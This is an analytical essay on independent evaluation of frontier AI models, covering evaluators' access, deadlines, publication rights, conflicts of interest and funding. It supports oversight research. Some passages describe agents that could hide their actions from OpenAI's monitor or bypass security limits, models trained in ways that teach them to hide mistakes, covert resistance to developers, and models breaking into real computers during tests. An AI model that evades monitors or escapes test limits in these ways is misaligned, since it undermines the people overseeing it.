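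Under the proposal, auditors should also be able to define their own measures and criteria and change the scope when they discover something unexpected. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. Its board should be able to read the full report even if the public version leaves out sensitive details.

### The evaluators' own minimum

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation rather than defining levels. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to study the subject of the evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard also recommends that evaluators see the developer's own test results and known weaknesses where relevant.

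SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned product, and another without filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. The developer sees a report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the gap affects its conclusions.

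SecureBio also withholds some of its test questions from developers and reports only overall scores, so that a company cannot train its model to pass particular tasks. It compares scores on the private questions with scores on the others, because a large difference could mean the model had already seen some of the answers.

If an evaluator follows AEF-1, readers can conclude that the findings are its own and can see what limited them, but not that the test was thorough or that the model is safe. The standard is voluntary and places obligations on the evaluators who adopt it but not on developers. An evaluator that gets too little time can either decline the work, or do what it can and disclose the problem.

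### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio disclosed that it was short of time when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1 warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

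In April 2026, SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days, with the biological filters off. It had six calendar days with Astra, a later model. Both periods are well below the minimum in Access Level 1.

Even so, SecureBio found in April that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its fixed biology questions. The model's results on longer tasks, in which it works as an agent, were strong but less conclusive. More time would probably not overturn a result as clear as the one on the fixed questions. But a model may fail a short test only because evaluators did too little to elicit its abilities, so rushed tests are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to show one the model lacks. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that extra time helps evaluators catch both kinds of error.

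Other evaluators work to similar deadlines. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give outsiders only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator rejects a short deadline, it loses its chance to test the model, and the developer can usually release it anyway.

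The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match the depth of outside testing to the risk. That advice is a weak defence for limited outside testing of Astra, because OpenAI placed the model at its highest level of hacking risk. A company that expects a new model to be so capable has reason to give outsiders more time to test it in other dangerous fields too.

Earlier access could reduce the conflict with release dates. Evaluators could do the slow work on a version saved during training, then spend the last few days repeating the most important tests on the finished model. They would have to watch for differences between the two versions, but they would already have working tests when they received the finished model.

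### Deep access with little freedom to publish

In summer 2026, OpenAI gave two outside researchers much deeper access, but tightly restricted what they could publish. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, in a project separate from the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

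The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with all of the user's permissions. Someone who could only prompt the finished product would have had little chance of finding a flaw in the company's internal monitoring.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They also had not checked OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards.

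There is good reason not to publish instructions for escaping a monitor, especially before the developer has fixed it. But METR and Redwood could have told readers that OpenAI had removed a passage without revealing what it said. If evaluators lack the right to do this, readers cannot tell whether the summary omits a harmless technical detail or the worst finding. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

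### The dispute over publication

The terms of that exercise were part of a wider dispute. In the week of 12 October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that the reviewers' reports might leak trade secrets and, according to The Straits Times, that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival.

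The dispute is hard to settle because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer rewards a model during training in a way that also teaches it to hide mistakes. An evaluator would need to describe those rewards to explain why the model deceives people, but a competitor could use the description to train a better model. A person familiar with the talks said this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

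On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments without undue delay, and let evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. A company could still protect its secrets under these terms. Their main effect would be to let the public know when something was missing.

Private interviews matter because an engineer may hesitate to criticise a safeguard if a manager is listening or will read the notes. But a company has an interest in knowing what its employees tell outsiders, particularly if some of them know how to copy its most valuable model. A workable rule might let staff speak privately about safety but forbid them to hand over files that the agreement does not cover.

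### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that largely met those terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. CNA also reports that METR can publish without prior approval.

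This is the top of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without permission, and have rights similar to METR's to challenge redactions. The top tier differs from the middle mainly in how much of the company evaluators can see.

SecureBio is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. The need for permission to publish is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that a developer may not suppress an unfavourable result. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. But those rights would be most useful during the review, because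 SecureBio may find that Anthropic has underestimated a danger.

Reuters reported that by mid-October Anthropic was still working on the partnership with Accenture's Faculty that it had announced in September, and that the company described all its arrangements except the one with METR as early-stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

METR's agreement comes closest to AAL-2, since its team can look across the company without having to rely on documents Anthropic has chosen. It may still fall short of Access Level 3. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, and an evaluator who can read a model's activations can also learn a good deal about its architecture. To reach Level 3, Anthropic would have to relax the restriction on architecture or find a way to run tests on the activations without showing them to METR.

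The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic chose METR and assigns each evaluator to a tier. METR's power to challenge redactions is a useful protection during the agreement, but it does not guarantee METR another agreement.

Still, METR soon published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models, a subject of great commercial importance to the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment, released on 5 November, raised concerns about how close leading companies were to building more powerful models without human involvement. Some people in the field called for new regulation. Anthropic had therefore allowed an outsider to publish something that could increase the political pressure on it.

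### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on their work, the assessors will receive source code, model versions saved during training, test data and technical documents, and will speak to the researchers responsible. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord of September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

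Apollo Research's published terms are the most detailed. Its six researchers will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether people could detect it by reading a model's reasoning.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models after their main training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

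The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, based on accounts by Reuters, NPR and the blogger thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length. A dash means that these accounts don't mention the term.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Team and time | Staff interviews and internal messages | Publication and redactions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Systems roughly equal to those open to Anthropic's risk teams | No approval needed; METR may publicly question narrow redactions | None, under METR's policy |
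| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | – | Narrower access than METR's | Anthropic must approve publication | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Approved staff, others on request; no Slack | Two reports; redactions for confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – |
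| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | – | No Slack | – | None, under METR's policy |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests after main training | Six weeks | Researchers who can give context; no Slack | No public results on internal-only models | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | – | No Slack | Some findings published; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – |

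Parts of OpenAI's programme are impressive when judged by access levels. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no company that gave evaluators more information about training data than Level 1 requires. Apollo will now see relevant training data, code, and records of how training rewarded the model. Apollo gets four months and Transluce gets six weeks, both longer than the 20 business days that many earlier tests failed to reach. Goodfire's study of model internals appears to be the kind of white-box work on a closed model that Charnock and colleagues had not found anywhere, though the study is mainly meant to help OpenAI.

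The programme looks weaker when judged by assurance levels. Each assessor studies a particular set of models, tests or training records. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Apollo could correctly report that training had not encouraged a model to resist control without examining whether OpenAI's managers had ignored a warning. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's project is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

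OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. OpenAI also intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 and show it how test results affect decisions to release a model. The public would learn more about OpenAI's criteria from that second project than from another set of test scores.

### What Apollo may use as evidence

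According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold something merely because it could make the company look bad. The promise is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping it, because a record can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and Apollo has to judge OpenAI's reason without seeing the record.

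Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was out of action for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI for the monitor's logs or a formal statement. If it got neither, it could not publish the claim, but it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

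The rule is partly sensible, because an engineer may misremember dates or not know that another monitor was running. An evaluator should look for written evidence before publishing a serious accusation. But the company being assessed controls both the records and the formal statement, so it can make an engineer's accurate remark unusable.

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer monitoring exercise in one respect, because they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers should therefore get some warning when a report relies on evidence they cannot see. Apollo described the project as a first step towards broader access and disclosure.

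### Altman's promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics say the November programme does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

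Slack matters because colleagues discuss problems there before anyone writes a formal report. An assessor who sees only the test results may never learn that staff discussed a warning and let a test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Von Arx also stressed that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

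OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

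Both descriptions can be accurate. Apollo may receive training records that many OpenAI employees never see, and still be unable to do what almost any employee can do, such as search old messages or talk freely to a colleague. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and the critics are right that Apollo's access falls short of that. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to give METR access much closer to an employee's. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft European rules would give the European Commission every level of access that a developer's own employees have, which would go at least as far as Anthropic's agreement.

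OpenAI could fairly say that it is trying four kinds of assessment at once, with four teams, and that it would be unwise to give them all unrestricted access immediately. The programme also covers models during training and internal use, whereas most earlier outside tests took place shortly before a model's release. But OpenAI called the programme a first phase and did not commit to a date for employee-like access. thezvi notes that its announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise, and worries that the company is retreating from that promise to the weaker Accord.

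### The three dismissed researchers

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the critics. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the new programme's terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it does not want outsiders to find.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. His account is useful because he saw the negotiations from inside, but he had just lost his job and has reason to judge the company harshly.

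The stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi takes no position on whether OpenAI was justified. If the three broke clear rules and exposed sensitive information, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, because it could hardly let outsiders into its most sensitive systems if each employee decided alone what to show them. If they shared only what the investigators needed to understand a serious accident, the dismissals would look much more like punishment for helping an investigation. The stated reason fits either case because it does not specify what they shared.

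Even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from helping outsiders. METR's investigators had to rely on OpenAI's staff to find and explain the data. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions but not mention a file the evaluator doesn't know about. OpenAI could reassure staff by publishing rules on what they may tell evaluators and protecting anyone who follows them.

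## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

Outside evaluators may be careful about what they say so that AI companies will keep giving them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they hold back "because we want them to let us back in".

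A developer can influence an evaluator through fees, the prospect of further work, free use of its models, other business, shares and future jobs. Evaluators may also have friends at the company. Refusing money from developers removes only the influence of fees and further paid work.

### Fees and the next contract

A fixed fee, paid whatever the result, gives an evaluator little reason to soften its findings. OpenAI says it pays its outside assessors on those terms. The hope of another contract gives the evaluator a stronger reason to do so. Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance that the developer leaves by 10 percentage points, publishing it costs the firm $1 million in expected revenue, even if nobody has threatened the firm.

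Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence depends on whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check may start to approve whatever they are shown, possibly without realising it.

Commercial testers have a reason to be honest, because they sell credibility and would lose it if a model they had praised caused serious harm. But they have a stronger reason to please the client, who decides within months whether to renew their contract. The harm might come years later, or nobody might connect it with a particular test.

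### Access and free computing

METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that this gives it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack were unpaid, but they admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced some of their drafting. The admission is a sign of honesty, but it is also direct evidence that the prospect of access can affect how a report is worded.

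Transluce faces a similar pressure at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will start six weeks of work in early December 2026 without payment, while OpenAI covers computing, equipment and temporary office space. The two organisations plan a follow-up for early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing up the first project while it negotiates access for the second.

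Transluce has some protection. It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then judge whether OpenAI was obstructive, but not whether Transluce asked for less than it wanted to seem reasonable.

METR's policy of taking no fees should also cover its work at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) does not mention a fee for the other two assessors, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI usually offers compensation, so some of the four may be paid.

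### Other business with the client

Accenture has other business with Anthropic besides the paid evaluation. Nine months before the two companies announced the evaluation, Anthropic (2025) described a partnership in which Accenture would set up a business group dedicated to Claude and train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. The companies would also sell a joint product to corporate IT heads and invest together in a centre for designing new services. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading other businesses to adopt a model that its own evaluators may find unsafe.

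The evaluators come from Faculty, a specialist unit, and may not be involved in those sales. But both parts of the business have the same parent company, whose managers could lose far more from a damaged partnership than from a cancelled evaluation. According to NPR, the companies' press releases on the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict.

Accenture has some advantages over a small evaluator. It is large enough to survive losing any one client, and its own customers would complain to it if Claude failed badly. These are good reasons to think its evaluators might report a serious fault, but weaker reasons to think Accenture would publish a finding that was merely bad for sales.

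Koivula and Tlaie compare such arrangements with the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. The case shows that a large and respected firm may fail to protect its own reputation, though a single case cannot show how often consulting work corrupts an audit.

An evaluator may also have to judge its own earlier work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. That work gives Apollo valuable knowledge for its new assessment, but could also make it reluctant to conclude that methods it helped study do not work.

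### Shares, jobs and friendships

Some of the people best qualified to test frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and they may still own shares they cannot sell for several years. Koivula and Tlaie point out that such an evaluator would lose money if a critical report hurt the company. A donor can have the same conflict. A nonprofit might refuse a developer's money but depend on a philanthropist who owns part of the developer.

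A small evaluator's owners may also hope that a developer will buy it, as OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. That could mean more useful or worth more money, so the refusal is weak evidence that Goodfire values its independence. thezvi also says that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work.

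Future jobs can have a similar effect. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass the people who would interview her. This can matter even if she has no offer, because a few large companies employ many of the people in her field.

Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to avoid. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

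OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team that assesses it, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for having this power over several of the assessors' teams. A company has good reason to keep out someone who might leak its secrets or who works for a rival. But it could also use security as a pretext to reject a known critic, and an evaluator may avoid nominating one.

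Conflicts of interest can also lead evaluators to exaggerate danger. Alarming results attract publicity, and donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund groups that find risks. A company that sells monitoring software, as Apollo does, could gain customers if people became more afraid of AI agents. Measures that only protect evaluators from developers don't address these incentives.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

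The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. State rules required the plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

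Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, differences between them are unlikely to explain the results. The study also shows that better auditing can change what companies do. But the researchers introduced several reforms together, so the main result does not show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied the central fund but not the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

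AI evaluators work under different conditions from Gujarat's pollution auditors. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it. Most of the risks that AI evaluators study have no comparable limit, so a biased evaluator can choose a lenient test without falsifying a number. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to make sense, whereas only a handful of groups can test whether a model would help someone make a virus.

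An AI test may be easier to check than a pollution reading. Smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second team repeat the test.

### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay them for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

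*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P began charging them partway through. Before S&P made the change, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterwards, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds for which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit.

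Because the ratings compared are for the same bond, a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the result. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. The pattern fits a conflict of interest mainly because the ratings rose where S&P had the most to gain.

Researchers disagree about whether competition made credit ratings worse. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, took business from the other two, their ratings rose and became less useful for predicting default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings after accounting for differences between industries.

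The 1974 change resembles the choice AI evaluators face because both concern who pays for an opinion that others rely on. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists makes this comparison in her interview with Jefferson Public Radio and warns that AI companies could also shop for favourable verdicts.

A lenient AI evaluator would be harder to recognise than a lenient rating agency. Investors eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, and can compare thousands of ratings with the results. But if an evaluator says that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without one are little evidence that the evaluator was right, because even a fairly dangerous model might never cause one.

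But a good rating currently matters more to a borrower than a good evaluation does to an AI developer. Many institutions are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a slightly better rating can bring in more buyers. AI evaluators would probably face more pressure if laws or insurers began to attach similar consequences to their verdicts.

### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests, and can go elsewhere if they dislike the result. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car.

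The study accounted for differences between the cars, but it was not an experiment, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways. The movement of customers between garages makes the explanation more convincing. A garage loses business when the owner of a car it failed goes elsewhere, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the owner chooses.

For advanced biology or alignment tests, AI developers may have only two or three evaluators to choose from, which gives a good evaluator some power to refuse bad terms. The New York study is more relevant to routine red-teaming, where a growing number of firms sell similar automated attacks. If developers cannot easily tell which firm is best, they may prefer the one that gives them the least trouble.

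The problem could be worse in AI for two reasons. A garage loses one small fee when a driver leaves, but a testing firm could lose much of its income when a single developer does. The driver also has to get a test from someone, whereas a developer can often skip outside evaluation altogether, so an evaluator may worry that the developer won't commission a report at all unless it expects a lenient one.

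### A flattering result from honest evaluators

A company can mislead the public even if every evaluator is competent and honest. Suppose it hires three evaluators to score how well a safeguard resists attack. Their scores are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If the company publishes only the best score, it will tend to overstate how well the safeguard works.

The average gap between two such scores is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. Three scores have three gaps between them, which add up to twice the distance from the lowest score to the highest. The average distance from lowest to highest is therefore 3/√π, or about 1.69. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the best score is on average half that distance above the truth:

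expected gain = 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations

If the safeguard's true score is 70 out of 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the company will publish a score of about 74 on average. If the pass mark is 75, a single evaluator would wrongly pass the safeguard 16% of the time, but at least one of three would do so 40% of the time. The table shows how the advantage grows as the company hires more evaluators.

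| Evaluators hired | Average gain from publishing the best score, in standard deviations | Chance that the best score is at least one standard deviation too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

Real evaluators often share methods, so their errors will not be fully independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the company's average gain from three evaluators falls from 0.85 to about 0.60 standard deviations, because the scores differ less. But shared methods may also make all three evaluators wrong in the same direction.

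*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) studies a similar problem in bond markets. In its model, issuers can inflate published ratings by choosing which ones to publish, even when the agencies are unbiased. The effect is larger for complex assets because the agencies disagree more about them. AI evaluations are also complex, and two competent teams may get very different scores because they use different software or different amounts of computing.

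A company can bias the published results without planning it in advance. It might hire three evaluators for good reasons and then quote the most favourable one in its system card. This is possible whenever the company controls which results appear, as it does when evaluators need its permission to publish.

If all three reports were public, readers could average them. If the reports' errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, compared with 5 for a single report, so the company would have bought better evidence for the same money.

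### Paying from a common fund

A common fund would most directly address an evaluator's dependence on a company's fees and its hope of repeat work. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies each pay in about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million a year, which they compare with what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

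The estimate uses companies' total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, but the levy would apply only to the part spent on general-purpose AI, so the fund might raise less. A developer that rents its computers would also pay little unless the formula counted rent. These problems can be fixed, and even $10 million from each of five companies would be a large sum for such a small field.

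Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to pay, thinks money for independent evaluation should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC. It says it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent.

The main objection to a pooled fund is that the companies could still control it together. Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They expect this structure to help with competition law, which limits agreements between rival companies. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessor could threaten to stop contributing.

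Government funding would end evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they test, but it would make them depend on politicians, who may want to attract AI companies or avoid bad news about a national champion. Britain's AISI shows that a public body can do serious testing, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-risk work. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated a risk it had agreed to cover, so it has a good reason to want an accurate report. That reason is weaker for a disaster too large for the insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

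None of these funds would solve the problem of access. METR already works without fees from developers, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their models.

### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

A company that cannot choose its evaluator cannot look for a lenient one, and the evaluator has less reason to please it. In a study in Gujarat, researchers assigned auditors at random. A regulator or an independent fund could assign AI evaluators the same way, an idea that has also come up in California.

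There may be too few evaluators for assignment by an outside body to work. If only two groups can test a model's knowledge of virology, both will know they are likely to be assigned to the same developer again. Assigning a hacking specialist to a biology test to preserve independence would produce a bad test. The assigning body could start with routine tests, which more evaluators can run, and let a developer object to an evaluator only for stated reasons, such as work for a rival.

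Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to change clients after a set period, as auditors of listed companies must in Britain. This would limit how dependent on a client, and how friendly with it, they become. But a new team has to learn where the company keeps its records and what is missing from them. METR's investigators discovered the falsified agent records only on their third visit to OpenAI, so replacing a team too early could help a company hide things.

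### Checking the evaluator's work

A second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's work, as technical staff did in Gujarat. It could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or rescore the saved transcripts without seeing the original verdicts. Random checks would also discourage carelessness in the tests that nobody repeats.

Repeat tests cost money and require the developer to show confidential material to more people. They are also least reliable when the result depends heavily on judgement. Two teams can easily agree on how often a filter blocked a fixed set of requests, but they may honestly disagree about whether a company's safety argument is convincing. Teams that use the same method may also reach the same wrong answer.

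The second evaluator may also want work from the same developer, so a fund or regulator should choose and pay it to keep it independent. Siegel-Singh recommends that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. This would add a cheaper check by people with no contract at stake.

### Publishing every report

Requiring companies to publish every report they commission would prevent the selective publication in the example of the three evaluators. This would work best if companies also had to register each evaluation before it started, as medical journals require for clinical trials. Readers would then know that three evaluations had taken place, even if one of the reports never appeared.

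The rule could also discourage useful tests. A developer may ask outsiders to attack an unfinished safeguard because it expects them to succeed and wants to fix the faults they find. If every such failure made the news, the developer might do more of this testing in-house. Full reports could also reveal attack methods. A narrower rule could cover only evaluations that the company uses to justify a release, and require a short public summary stating the main result and any redactions.

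Even that rule would not stop a company from picking a lenient evaluator at the start. It could hire one firm known for generous scores and publish everything that firm wrote. To prevent this, someone other than the company must choose the evaluator.

### Limits on jobs, shares and other business

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among the protocols for its four assessors. A waiting period makes a future job less valuable as a reward for a lenient report, but it also makes evaluation a less attractive career. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Some of the best candidates might refuse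 to join an evaluator if they then couldn't work in much of the industry for a year or two after leaving.

An evaluator can more easily bar its staff from holding shares in the companies they test. Staff who cannot sell their shares could work on other developers' models until they can, though this may keep the person who best understands a system from testing it.

Banning evaluators from doing other business with the developers they evaluate would address Accenture's conflict at Anthropic. After the Enron scandal, the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audited. A similar rule for AI would force large consultancies to choose between promoting a model and judging it. Many would probably choose promotion because the market is much larger, and the field would lose firms with staff to spare. Until there are more evaluators, it may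 be better to let such firms run narrow tests, provided they disclose their business ties in every report, and to keep them out of decisions about whether a developer is safe.

A waiting period cannot prevent friendships, but an evaluator can disclose close relationships and keep the people concerned out of the final judgement. In a signed letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to rely on evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts and keep full editorial control. They also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group for a harsh report, because the others would still have access and could say whether they agreed.

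A legal right of access would protect evaluators more firmly, because a developer could not shut them out after a bad report. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that evaluators may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

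## What new risks does outside testing bring?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still do harm if it loses control of the model it is testing. To measure hacking skill, testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards and tell it to break into simulated computers. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real computers during tests that involved Irregular, a commercial firm that tests offensive cyber skills. Britain's AISI had a similar accident in one of its own tests.

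### The accidents

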